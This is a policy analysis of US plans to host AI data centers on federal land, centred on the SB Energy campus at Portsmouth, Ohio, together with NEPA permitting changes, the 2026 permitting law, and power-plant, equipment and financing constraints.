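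On 20 March, the Department of Energy announced a 10 GW data center development "at the Portsmouth Site", along with 10 GW of new power generation, nearly all of it gas. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) names the Department of Commerce and the utility AEP Ohio as partners. Senior officials attended a groundbreaking ceremony the same month.

SB Energy then applied to the state on 28 May for permission to build on private land. The application described a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres, mostly farmland north and east of the old plant. A spokesperson told Forster that the company planned a total of 10 GW across the federal and private land and had not decided how to divide it. The federal site has radioactive and other contamination, and its cleanup will continue into the 2030s. Forster could not establish how much of the site was ready for building.

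DOE says in an undated fact sheet that it is leasing land at the former plant to an SB Energy affiliate for the campus. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* also places the campus on federal land. But the permit applications pointed to private parcels, and they are better evidence of where the company would build first because an application has to identify the land. DOE can be leasing land for the campus even if the first buildings are on neighboring private land.

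The best-known lease at Portsmouth is a separate one for the buildings. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of computing capacity, to be built in phases through 2032. SB Energy will own and run the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that the first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and will draw mainly on the existing grid. The lease doesn't establish that any of the buildings will stand on federal land.

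The plan calls for up to 17 buildings, and SB Energy planned to start construction in October. That month, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh was still promoting the project as possibly the world's largest data center (Steffen 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). Satellite images from 27 October to 10 November showed cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Route 23, Ohio*).

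The company was also still negotiating with the state and the county. Forster (2026) reports in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that by mid-November the company had halved the area in its permit application after concerns about cultural sites. On 18 November, Pike County's commissioners approved a term sheet, a non-binding outline of a deal. Salley (2026) notes in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that it had been finished only that morning. The term sheet describes a campus "at and around" the old plant, on several thousand acres.

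Federal land was supposed to spare developers much of this local work, but at Portsmouth it didn't, because SB Energy also wanted private land and local governments could offer tax exemptions. The government's most useful contribution may have been the old plant's power supply. In filings quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy attributes some of the available transmission capacity to the plant's retirement. That supports the institute's preference for former industrial sites, whoever owns the land.

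There are good reasons to doubt the schedule. When SB Energy filed to go public, it was operating solar farms and batteries but no data centers or gas plants, according to Latitude Media. OpenAI's leases include termination rights tied to construction milestones. The power plants that most of the campus needs had no financing in November.

Portsmouth is the closest the government has come to creating a Special Compute Zone. The planned campus is twice the minimum size, it uses an old nuclear site, and two federal departments helped arrange it. But the institute wanted a standing federal program that would make it easier to build in many regions, while this arrangement is for one developer, and no law or order gives the next company the same treatment. OpenAI could also divide the capacity between training and serving users, so the finished campus might not contain a 5 GW training cluster.

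### Progress against the deadlines

| Site | Project | Furthest stage known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, 10 GW, about 8 GW of computing for OpenAI | Tenant signed; land cleared; no foundations |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, $100 billion | Announced |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, 2 GW | Negotiating a lease |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Open to one or more developers | Proposals invited |
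| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Proposals turned down |
| Five Air Force bases | At least 100 MW each | Proposals invited |

None of these sites had an operating data center. Biden's order asked for construction to begin by January 2026, but Portsmouth's groundbreaking ceremony came two months later. Portsmouth is also set to miss the order's last deadline, full operation by the end of 2027, because its first 800 MW is due in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

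Trump's revocation meant those deadlines were no longer legally binding, but DOE had also set the 2027 target for itself. No one can know whether Biden's schedule would have worked. It gave departments six months to choose developers and another six to obtain every permit, then gave developers two years to build, so a delay at any stage would have used up most of the slack. DOE was already about five months behind when Idaho invited proposals.

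Private developers moved faster in the same period, most clearly at Colossus 2. The comparison is a little unfair because the federal program began later and its first sites needed cleanup or new power plants, but those requirements are also drawbacks of building on such land.

### RAND's ranking

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (March 2026) compared 17 DOE sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants to assess which could support very large AI data centers by 2030. It scored each site on energy supply, connection to the energy system, other infrastructure, the environment, and government and community conditions.

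Most sites had moderate potential. The three that ranked highest were Stargate, the private campus in Texas; Pantex, also in Texas; and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. DOE owns the last two and had put both on its list of 16 sites, but it chose neither for its first four. One possible reason is that both do work on nuclear weapons, which might make officials reluctant to bring in private tenants.

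A private campus ranked alongside the best federal ones, so a good site evidently doesn't have to be federally owned. RAND's advice to reuse existing infrastructure is consistent with this, and with what happened in Ohio. In an earlier RAND paper, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) rated Portsmouth's potential as medium and thought DOE investment could raise it to high. The 2026 plan involves far more spending on power than a routine upgrade, and most of the money is supposed to come from outside DOE.

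### Objections to using public land

The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, wants to ban private data centers on public land. Its *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that the AI boom has no clear public benefit and that nobody has resolved the risks of supplying data centers with the resources they need, so there is little justification for handing public land to technology companies. The ban proposed in the institute's *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land* would also cover supporting facilities such as power plants and gas pipelines.

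If Congress won't go that far, AI Now suggests it require data centers on public land to follow state and local permitting rules where they draw on aquifers or transmission lines. Local authorities could then refuse a project. This would remove much of the advantage that Anthropic saw in federal land, which AI Now would presumably welcome.

Supporters reply that federal sites can reduce the pressure on communities. FDD argues that using them would encourage developers to spread computing across the country and that on-site power would ease the load on local grids. The old enrichment plants are good candidates because they were industrial sites for decades and used a lot of electricity and water. A data center there displaces much less than one on farmland or open range.

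This reply is convincing for the contaminated land but much less so for the private fields around it, and Portsmouth may use both. A ban on federal leases would probably not have protected those fields either, because SB Energy already had options to buy them and could have tried to put more of the campus there.

Local governments also stand to lose tax revenue, since a developer pays no property tax on land that DOE owns. Pike County (2026) proposes to replace property taxes on the buildings with fixed payments. Each working building would bring about $5.4 million a year for 15 years, and SB Energy would pay another $120 million early:

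17 buildings × $5.41 million × 15 years + $120 million ≈ $1.5 billion

The county would receive the full amount only if the company built all 17. It also negotiated other payments, but without a final agreement none of the money is secure.

The promises about electricity and water have the same weakness. The Department of Energy says SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission and make spare power available to the grid. OpenAI says that, once filled, the cooling system will use about as much water as an office building. If the companies keep these commitments, they will address much of AI Now's concern about resources, but not its objection about public benefit, which is mainly a disagreement about what AI is worth to people who don't own it.

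A blanket ban seems too broad for places like Portsmouth and Paducah, where few others want the land. AI Now has a stronger case on undisturbed land, where a data center could displace wildlife or recreation for decades. A rule that opened only former industrial sites would address much of AI Now's concern and still leave the government plenty of land, including the sites it has found easiest to offer.

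### Federal land and short timelines

Leasing federal land makes sense even for those who don't expect AGI soon. A 50-year lease can be worth signing even if demand for computing grows slowly, and a developer who expects AGI in 2045 still needs a site with power. DOE's preference for new reactors in Idaho also suits a planner who expects demand to last well into the 2030s.

Federal land is less attractive if AGI is expected very soon. The first data centers at Portsmouth will open in 2028 at the earliest, so someone who expected AGI by 2027 would have gained nothing from the site and should have expanded private campuses that already had power. The policy makes the most sense for someone who expects five to ten more years of rapid growth.

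The full zone proposal depends more on urgency than opening federal land does. The government gives up little by opening land, but organizing permits, loans and equipment around 5 GW clusters is worth the trouble only if a few enormous clusters matter a great deal and the market would build them too late. A short AGI timeline would be a reason to think so, but so would the competition with other countries that Fist and Datta emphasized.

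## Environmental review and permits

The Institute for Progress proposed several ways to shorten or avoid NEPA reviews. Biden and Trump both ordered the milder measures, but neither used the emergency powers it recommended. A Supreme Court ruling in 2025 and a law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 probably changed environmental review more than either order did.

### How NEPA delays a project

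A federal loan, a federal permit or a lease of federal land can trigger a NEPA review, but a data center on private land may need none of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) found no federal permit that every project requires. Federal agencies more often get involved because of the power supply or the terrain. A reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a gas pipeline may need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and filling in a wetland may require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Dozens of data centers have skipped wetland permits since a court narrowed the Clean Water Act, according to Willson's *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (2026).

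When NEPA does apply, the agency chooses one of three levels of review:

| Level | When an agency uses it | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This type of action normally has no significant effect | 1–2 days at the Department of Energy (DOE), 177 days at the Forest Service | Not tracked |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is unlikely, or nobody knows | 565 days at the Forest Service | $5,000 to $200,000 |
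| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is likely | 4.6 years | $250,000 to $2 million |

The Institute for Progress takes these times and costs from a 2014 Government Accountability Office report, so they are old. For a project worth billions, the time matters far more than the cost. An agency that started a 4.6-year impact statement on the day Biden signed his order would finish in August 2029, about 20 months after the order's target date for running the data centers at full capacity.

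Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) examined more than 31,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that agencies had used categorical exclusions, which avoid a fuller review, for 91 percent of them. A gigawatt data center campus is probably less likely to qualify for one, since the same analysis found that larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get a fuller review.

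Lawsuits add more time. NEPA requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to avoid it, so opponents usually challenge the study. They argue that the agency overlooked an effect or a reasonable alternative, and if a judge agrees, the agency may have to redo part of it. The opponents can then sue over the revised study. Datta and a coauthor call this cycle the "litigation doom loop". The threat of a suit also slows projects that nobody sues over, because agencies write longer studies to protect themselves and lenders wait to see whether a permit will survive.

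### Exclusions and early loans

The Institute for Progress wanted agencies to write new categorical exclusions for data centers and their energy sources. An exclusion exempts a project from the environmental study it would otherwise need, but other environmental laws still apply. Some agencies use exclusions for nearly all their projects. In fiscal year 2022, more than 99.5 percent of federal highway projects used one.

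An agency can legally exclude from detailed environmental review only the types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect. A fiber-optic cable or a short power line might qualify, but a campus with several gigawatts of gas turbines almost certainly would not. The agency could try excluding the parts one at a time, but opponents could then argue that it had split up a large project to avoid studying it as a whole.

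The institute's most original proposed exclusion concerned DOE loans. DOE can lend to a company building a small modular reactor, but it can't pay out the money until the NEPA review ends, which in practice means waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well. By then the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on design, siting and licensing. Some of that spending qualifies for the loan, but the company bears the whole loss if the project fails before approval. Fist and Datta proposed excluding activities with little or no physical effect, such as design work and buying materials, from NEPA review. DOE could then release the loan in stages as the project reached agreed milestones.

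They pointed to existing exclusions for routine financing at the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, but these are imperfect precedents. Agriculture's exclusion covers purchases and leases where the agency foresees little or no change in the property's use, whereas a reactor loan is meant to get a reactor built. Opponents could also argue that a department that has already put $200 million into a project can no longer review it impartially. Paying in stages partly answers this objection because DOE could still stop funding the project, but it would have a financial reason to continue.

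Borrowing another agency's exclusion is legally safer because Congress explicitly allowed it in 2023. The borrowing agency identifies an exclusion that fits, consults the agency that wrote it, tells the public and documents the decision. It can't change the exclusion's substance, so all the limits on size, location and use still apply.

### Emergencies, secrecy and endangered species

Fist and Datta also suggested using a regulation that let agencies make alternative arrangements for NEPA review in an emergency, after consulting the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Defense Department had used it during the Gulf War in 1990. But a company that spends years planning a data center would have trouble convincing a judge that it faces a comparable emergency. CEQ later rescinded its regulations, including this one, in the first half of 2025.

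A related proposal was to classify parts of a review to keep the details from the public, "effectively limiting the ability of potential opponents to challenge projects through litigation", as the institute puts it. This would be hard to apply to a commercial campus whose owner advertises its size and location. Officials might legitimately classify the security plan, but extending that secrecy to the gas turbines' emissions would be difficult.

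The Endangered Species Act exempts a project, whatever its effect on protected species, if the Secretary of Defense finds the exemption necessary for national security. Of the institute's emergency proposals, using this exemption has the clearest basis in a statute. It is also narrow, because NEPA and the clean air and water laws would still apply. The secretary would have to make the finding for a private company's data center, which might be plausible if the data center trains military models but much less so if it runs a shopping assistant.

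### The "without regard" clause

The institute's boldest legal argument relies on the lending powers in Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The act's definition of national defense includes energy production and construction, so Fist and Datta reason that power plants for AI data centers could qualify for loans. The government can make these loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta say courts have generally interpreted similar clauses broadly, and that this one probably exempts the loans from procedural requirements like NEPA's. Agencies could then write a shorter review for data centers or waive review. Fist and Datta think the clause might also override local zoning and state environmental rules.

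They admit that this would break with current practice. DPA projects "have required NEPA reviews to date", and federal regulations required them too. Nobody can be sure how a court would read the clause. Because it appears in a provision about finance, a judge could decide that it lifts only the usual limits on government lending. Congress could also have named NEPA if it had wanted to set that law aside.

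Fist and Datta expect judges to defer to the president on national security, and cite *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. It concerned whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study of a site that could store nuclear weapons, when even the presence of the weapons was secret. The case is not a close precedent for a loan to a gas plant in Ohio.

A developer who skips the review and later loses in court could also have a half-built power plant and no valid approval, which may be worse than having waited. Lenders would notice that risk, and the institute's main aim was to reduce their uncertainty. Presidents with other priorities could also use the argument. The institute's source for it is a Roosevelt Institute paper that proposed using the DPA to strengthen workers and speed up clean energy.

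In 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to amend the Defense Production Act to speed up power projects for critical AI infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The sponsors may only have wanted certainty, but an amendment would be a much safer basis for building than the existing clause.

### Permits under the two orders

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025) relied on a programmatic review, in which an agency studies the common effects of a type of project once so that later reviews of individual sites can be shorter. The Defense Department was to finish one on AI data centers by the close of bidding, around the end of April 2025. The departments were to assign staff to NEPA reviews of data centers and finish consultations on endangered species within 90 days where feasible.

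Clean Air Task Force found that impact statements that built on a programmatic review were completed faster than ordinary ones, though agencies rarely used this method for clean energy. The programmatic review has to be completed first, however. Biden's order gave the Defense Department about three and a half months for it, but allowed it to finish "as soon thereafter as possible" if it needed longer.

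Trump's order applies to "qualifying projects" on any land, while most of Biden's permitting measures covered only federal sites. A project qualifies if it meets the $500 million or 100 MW threshold, if it protects national security, or if one of four secretaries designates it. The Federal Register text defines a data center project as one with more than 100 MW of new AI load, so every such project already meets the threshold. The other two criteria matter mainly for power plants, transmission lines and factories that make equipment for data centers.

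Trump's order gave agencies ten days to tell the Council on Environmental Quality which of their existing exclusions could help such projects. It lets agencies rely on "any sufficient basis" to create new exclusions, and it doesn't tell them to consider public comments first, as Biden had.

Under the 2023 amendments, a loan or grant doesn't trigger NEPA if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it. Trump's order adds a new presumption that this is the case whenever federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. A $4.9 billion federal loan for a $10 billion power plant would therefore presumably not trigger a review by itself. The plant would still need a review if it were built on federal land or required a federal wetland permit.

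The 50 percent figure comes from the order, not the statute, so a court could reject it. A lender with a 30 percent share can have a great deal of control if it attaches enough conditions. This conflicts with the institute's own plan to make federal help conditional on strong security. The more closely the government supervised a borrower's security, the harder it would be to claim that the government lacked control over the project.

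Both orders also use FAST-41, the federal program for coordinating permits. Agencies agree on a joint timetable for a covered project and publish it online. The program sets deadlines without lowering any environmental standard. Under Biden's order, developers had to apply first. Trump's order lets agencies nominate projects and instructs the program's director to help eligible ones get full coverage.

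| Institute for Progress proposal | EO 14141 | EO 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| New exclusions | Yes, for federal sites | Yes, for any qualifying project |
| Borrowed exclusions | Yes | Yes |
| Loans for design work before review ends | No | No, but presumes no review if federal money is under half the cost |
| Emergency arrangements under NEPA | No | No |
| National-security exemption for endangered species | No, aims for consultation within 90 days | No, one consultation covers ten years of common construction work |
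| DPA clause to loosen or override NEPA | No | No |

### Seven County and the end of the common rules

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the agency had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges must defer substantially to agencies on what to study, and that the agency did not need to examine the effects of separate projects that the railway might encourage.

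The ruling weakened the lawsuits that the institute had complained about. An agency that leases land for a data center now has a stronger argument for leaving out of its review, for example, a distant gas field that supplies the data center's power plant. A plant on the same campus would be harder to leave out, because the agency could not easily call it a separate project. The ruling came from a railway dispute that began before any of the blueprints, so it did not result from the think tanks' work.

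After CEQ rescinded the rules that had applied to every agency for more than four decades, each agency had to rely on its own. The Department of Energy's *Revision of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2025) cites the Supreme Court's description of NEPA as a "purely procedural statute" and moves most of the department's procedures out of the Code of Federal Regulations. This gives developers a faster process, but the process is no more predictable, since DOE can change procedures outside the code more easily, including under the next administration.

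### What agencies had issued by late 2026

Agencies often used their power to borrow one another's categorical exclusions. The Department of the Interior adopted 15 on 27 June 2025, nearly a month before Trump's order, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Adopts Categorical Exclusions under NEPA Section 109*. The following February, the Air Force, which was offering land on five bases to data center developers, adopted 16 from the Department of Energy (Department of Energy's *Department of the Air Force Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026)). They cover projects such as radio towers and stormwater control.

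Two more came from the Department of Agriculture in June 2026. They show how modest a borrowed exclusion can be. One covers utility facilities on sites of up to ten acres. The other covers power lines, but the more power a line can carry, the shorter it has to be:

- any length below 69 kilovolts (kV)
- up to 25 miles below 230 kV
- up to three miles at 230 kV or more, and not to connect major new power plants to the grid

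A gigawatt campus usually needs lines in the highest class, so the exclusion would help with at most the last three miles of line. Borrowing it from the Department of Agriculture was not especially quick either. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026) dates the consultation to August 2025, ten months before the adoption.

The closest fit for a data center is a categorical exclusion for new buildings that DOE adopted from the Coast Guard in July 2026. It requires a developed or previously disturbed site, which suits the department's old industrial land. But the project must also substantially comply with local zoning, add little traffic and match the scale of nearby buildings. Few gigawatt campuses could meet all these conditions. The zoning condition also restores some of the local government influence that using federal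 land was supposed to remove. DOE's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026) gives battery recycling and mineral processing as examples of the exclusion's use and does not mention data centers.

DOE went much further for nuclear power. In February 2026 it created an exclusion that covers the siting, construction and operation of advanced reactors (Department of Energy, *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, 2026), although the institute had asked it to exclude only early spending on a reactor. The exclusion applies only to DOE's own decisions, and a commercial reactor still needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

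In April 2026, CEQ issued guidance to agencies on creating exclusions and borrowing those of other agencies. In the most extreme cases, an exclusion can cut a permit's timeline from several years to a few weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026). The Army Corps also issued a nationwide permit that explicitly covers small wetland fills for AI data centers, according to the Compute Law Blog. Both orders had told the Corps to consider such a permit.

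FAST-41 was slower to reach data centers. Of its 85 active projects in fiscal year 2025, 43 were mines, according to the Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The first data center project joined on 2 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump's order. It adds two buildings to a campus near Richmond, Virginia, where the developer QTS had already built four. The Permitting Council (2026) says that QTS expects to start construction by January 2028, up to 21 months after the project joined. Colossus 2 took about that long to go from nothing to 946 MW.

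The planned 10 GW campus at Portsmouth gained FAST-41 coverage in June 2026, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The council's director has said that its methods cut the time per project by 25 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*. The Compute Law Blog puts the saving at roughly 18 months. The two figures agree only for a project that would otherwise take six years, so one of them probably overstates the typical saving.

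More projects may soon test these tools. The government was considering 35 data center developments on public land, 17 of them campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*.

### The law of December 2026

Congress then changed the statutes, which an executive order could not do, by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Act sets tighter deadlines for reviews and permits, gives developers more protection from lawsuits, and limits states' power to block projects over water quality (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*).

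The Senate had passed the act by 62 votes to 33. According to AiSeek's Japanese-language summary, *上下両院で可決、許認可法案をトランプ大統領に送付* (2026), a federal grant or loan no longer triggers NEPA by itself under the act. If so, Congress has replaced Trump's legally doubtful 50 percent presumption with a broader and legally safer rule, and has removed much of the need for the institute's loan exclusion. A reactor developer would still have to wait for a nuclear license.

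*Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026), a hostile account, notes that the bill met all three main demands of a coalition letter on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. That match is closer than any in the two orders. But the letter's first demand was for Congress to pass the provisions of the SPEED Act, an existing House bill, so the signatories didn't invent the policy, though their letter may have helped with votes.

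Even this law may do less for data centers than for the power lines they need, because most data centers are on private land and are regulated by state and local authorities. Three days before Trump signed the law, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules facing developers as more fractured than ever.

### Local residents

Critics object that faster review shuts out the people who will live beside a data center. A NEPA study is often their first detailed account of a project's noise, water use and exhaust, and the comment period may be their only chance to respond before an agency decides. A categorical exclusion can remove both the study and the comment period. The public may not get to comment on the exclusion itself either, since the Council on Environmental Quality (2026) advises agencies that NEPA doesn't require them to seek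 comments when they create one.

Fist and Datta reply that a project excluded from review must still obey substantive environmental laws. A legal limit on emissions protects a resident worried about smog more than a long report does. Review delays also harm the environment when they hold up clean power. In the Clean Air Task Force's data, nearly 21,000 review documents concerned low-carbon technologies, compared with nearly 11,000 for fossil fuels.

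This was a good reply in early 2025, but it depends on the other laws staying strong. Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could raise health risks from pollution or shift costs onto families. In July 2026 the administration moved to exempt data centers' power plants from acid-rain rules (Stan, *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency also proposed a change that would allow air pollution permits without publicizing them (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers*). Residents who have lost the NEPA study can't use the air permit process instead if they don't know about the permit.

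Shutting residents out may not even save time, because a developer who saves a year on the federal review gains nothing if it then loses a county vote. Liu and colleagues report that in the November 2026 elections, voters and local governments passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. New governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting them. Many of these opponents would object to a data center however carefully an agency had studied it.

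### Permits without a short timeline

The demand for faster permits does not depend on AGI. A 4.6-year review is a problem for anyone building a power line, and the new law passed with bipartisan support as a jobs and cost-of-living measure.

The institute's emergency proposals would waive NEPA through the DPA or treat a data center as an emergency, which would save a few years but carry a serious legal risk and cause some environmental harm. That could be a reasonable trade if AGI is three years away and the country that builds it first gains a lasting advantage, but not if the data center will mostly run coding assistants, since the company could wait for its permit and still find customers.

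## Power plants, equipment and finance

The Institute for Progress and CSIS both considered power the main obstacle to building more AI computing in the United States. They wanted the government to drop Biden's clean power rule and help pay for new power plants, and the institute also wanted data centers to get scarce equipment first. Trump dropped the rule in July 2025. In April 2026 he began using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to finance energy projects, but the money announced since then has gone mostly to old coal plants and the public grid.

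### Idle chips and scarce power

The Institute for Progress estimates that in 2024 a data center cost about $45,000 to build for each Nvidia H100 chip it held. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year per chip. Electricity costs about 5 percent as much, or $560 a year. At these prices, an idle hour wastes $1.28 of equipment per chip and saves 6 cents of electricity, so a company would lose less by paying double for electricity than by leaving its chips idle a tenth of the time.

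AI companies therefore want firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock, and they want it soon. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators, according to McGeady and colleagues. Electricity from these generators cost far more than electricity from a large gas plant.

According to the same CSIS report, the country ran short of power while it kept building power plants because wind and solar farms replaced coal plants that closed. American generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but planners count only the part of a plant's capacity that is likely to be available when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states in and around the mid-Atlantic, counts 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. If those percentages held nationwide, the capacity available at peak would have stayed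 flat or fallen since 2010. This is a rough estimate, because sun and wind differ by region.

More power lines would let data centers draw on distant plants, but a new line takes ten years on average. Builders added about 4,000 miles of line in 2013 and only about 500 a decade later. According to IFP, one line from Kansas to Indiana needed approval from 1,700 landowners, and many were still holding out more than ten years after it was proposed.

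Power plants also wait for permission to connect to the grid. In 2024 the queue held about 2,600 GW of proposed plants and batteries, but developers usually withdraw more than 70 percent of such projects. The grid upgrades developers have to pay for often cost at least half as much as the plant itself.

Fist and Datta therefore recommended behind-the-meter power, or generating electricity at the data center's own site. This avoids the wait for a line but requires turbines and transformers, which were also scarce. In their summary of Part III, they describe GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, as reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Later in the paper they cite a report that it *could* sell out, which is also how Datta put it on ChinaTalk. McGeady and colleagues describe order books extending past 2028 and conclude that a plant ordered in March 2025 would probably not run before 2030.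 On either account, a company without a place in the queue would probably have to wait until at least 2030.

### Energy sources for 2030

Fist and Datta ranked energy sources mainly by how soon they could be running. The table combines their estimates with those of CSIS and of Della Rocca, who developed Biden's order.

| Source | When it could help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Two or three years to build, but around 2030 for a new turbine order | Turbines |
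| Solar with batteries | Before 2030 | Land, and enough storage for round-the-clock supply |
| Restarted reactors | 2025 to 2028 | Only a few closed plants can reopen |
| Geothermal | By 2028 for conventional plants, later for new designs | New designs unproven at large scale |
| Small modular reactors | 2030s | Fuel, factories and financing |
| New large reactors | Early 2030s at best | Cost overruns |
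| Fusion | Perhaps 20 years | No commercial reactor exists |

In October 2024, Fist and Datta wrote in Part II that solar and wind were mostly unsuitable for AI data centers because their supply is intermittent. But a few months later, Fist said on ChinaTalk that solar and batteries should be built wherever possible. Batteries can store solar power for use at night, although a gigawatt campus needs a great many of them.

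New reactors came late in the ranking because almost nobody had recently built one quickly. The first small modular reactors in Russia and China took 11 and 9 years from construction to operation. American factories could not make large nuclear forgings, and a new large reactor would take at least six years even if everything went well. The two recent reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost $32 billion, including $18 billion of overruns.

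### The 1,500 wells

Next-generation geothermal plants make their own underground reservoirs. A company drills into hot rock, fractures it and pumps cold water down one well. Two more wells bring the heated water up to generate electricity. The Institute for Progress assumes that each set of three wells produces 10 MW:

5,000 MW ÷ 10 MW per set = 500 sets

500 sets × 3 wells = 1,500 wells

At Fist and Datta's rate of three wells per 10 MW, building 5 GW of geothermal power in five years would take 1,500 wells, or 300 a year. They calculated that if the oil and gas wells drilled in five shale regions over the previous five years had been geothermal wells, they could have supported more than 130 GW. That is about 39,000 wells, 26 times as many as the 5 GW would need. About 61 percent of oil and gas workers already have skills they could use in geothermal work.

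The example assumes that the hot rock performs as expected and that developers can raise the money. It also assumes 10 MW per set of wells, though Fervo's early geothermal plant, Project Red, produced only 3.5 MW in total. At 3.5 MW per set, 5 GW would need about 4,300 wells, which the drilling industry could probably also manage.

The weaker assumptions concern the equipment above ground and the order in which plants are built. Geothermal plants also need generating equipment, and Fist and Datta list their turbines among the scarce items. Fervo's next project, in Utah, was planned at 400 MW, with the first 70 MW due in 2026. A 5 GW region would need more than 12 plants of that size, and lenders would want to see the first one work before paying for the rest. The calculation is good evidence that drilling capacity would not be the limit, but much weaker evidence that 5 GW could be running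 by 2030. Della Rocca expected the new designs to become realistic only after 2028.

### Who pays if a new kind of plant fails

New power plants lack money even though AI companies are rich and spend little of their budget on electricity. Fist and Datta attribute this to the "cost of uncertainty", the possible loss from delays and overruns that nobody can estimate in advance. A power project normally needs investors who own it, lenders, and a customer who agrees to buy the electricity, and none of them wants to bear that loss. Investors demand a very high return to cover it, and banks prefer technologies with a long record.

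The AI companies had mostly signed power purchase agreements, under which they pay only for electricity that a plant delivers, so even a generous price does not help a developer who runs out of money during construction. NuScale, the first American company with an approved small reactor design, had a deal with a group of utilities in Utah. When its costs rose, it asked the group to buy 80 percent of the output instead of 26 percent, at a price about 50 percent higher. The utilities declined and the project collapsed. Amazon took more of the risk when it invested $500 million in X-energy, another reactor developer. Fist and Datta wanted other companies to do the same.

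Fist and Datta propose that the government share the risk of building new power plants through loans and purchase commitments under Title III of the Defense Production Act. The Department of Energy's loan office could also lend to companies that reuse old coal plants and power lines. Companies spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers might be able to bear the risk themselves, but Fist and Datta reply that some of the uncertainty comes from the government's own permit process, which companies can't control. This is a better argument for faster permits than for public loans, because drilling and reactor design would be risky even with instant permits. The case for loans is stronger if the first plants make later ones cheaper for everyone, since the first buyer would not capture all of that benefit.

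### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require companies to fill defense-related orders first, at very little cost to the government. Fist and Datta wanted this priority for turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear going to data centers. The priority can extend down the supply chain, for example to the special steel in a transformer's core.

A priority order can't by itself increase the supply of turbines. If a manufacturer is at full capacity, moving a data center up the queue moves a utility or a factory back. Priority for parts and raw materials might raise output a little, but otherwise the policy mostly changes who waits. Siemens and Mitsubishi, two of the largest suppliers, are foreign companies, so an American order might have less power over them.

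Favoritism is another danger. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked what would stop a president from giving all the gas turbines to a close adviser who was building AI data centers. Datta suggested that Congress, which usually renews the DPA with support from both parties, add safeguards at the next renewal. Della Rocca thought lawsuits would provide a check. Neither would help much with turbines delivered before Congress or a judge acted.

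### The CSIS proposals

CSIS published its recommendations in March 2025, in a report funded by OpenAI, which would benefit from many of them. For the years to 2030, McGeady and colleagues wanted emergency powers focused on Northern Virginia, where data centers waited longest, to speed up delayed transmission lines and new power plants, including offshore wind farms. They also wanted federal regulators to confirm that they had no authority over a data center and power plant with no connection to the public grid.

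The report was more cautious about data centers that take power from an existing nuclear plant. For everyone else on the grid, this is like the plant suddenly closing. The report suggested letting DOE approve such deals case by case until about 2030, perhaps only if the companies paid for an equal amount of new generation. That condition would cost AI companies money, so OpenAI's funding doesn't explain all of the report's recommendations.

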